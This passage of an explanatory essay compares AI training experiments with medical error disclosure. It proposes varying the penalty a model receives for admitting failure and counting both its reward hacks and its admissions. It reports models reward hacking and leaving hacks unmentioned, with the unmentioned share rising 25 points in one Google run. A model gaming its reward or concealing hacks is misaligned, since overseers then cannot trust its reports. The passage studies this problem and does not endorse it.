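*Countdown-Code* changed the size of a penalty and counted hacks, and Feng and colleagues counted both failures and admissions. A developer could combine the two approaches by training versions of a model that differ only in the penalty for admitting failure, then counting how often each version fails and how often it admits failing. Medicine has no equivalent experiment. New Zealand's 2005 reform changed the professional penalty, but it also changed who qualified for compensation, and nobody had counted how many errors doctors disclosed before the reform.

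The developer would need many runs because, on Feng and colleagues' figures for the small model, two runs with identical scoring would typically differ by about 20 percentage points in how often the model admitted failure. In Google's accidental experiment, the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose by 25 points, in a single run. Google's models may be much steadier, and Feng and colleagues did not see such large variation in every family of models they tried, but Google would need repeated runs to be sure that the penalty caused the whole rise.

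With enough runs, the developer could also tell whether a larger penalty deterred hacks or led the model to conceal them. If the model admitted half as many hacks, the developer could check the training records to see whether the total had halved too. If disclosed errors halved at a hospital, the hospital would not know whether its staff had become more careful or more secretive unless somebody searched patients' charts for undisclosed errors.
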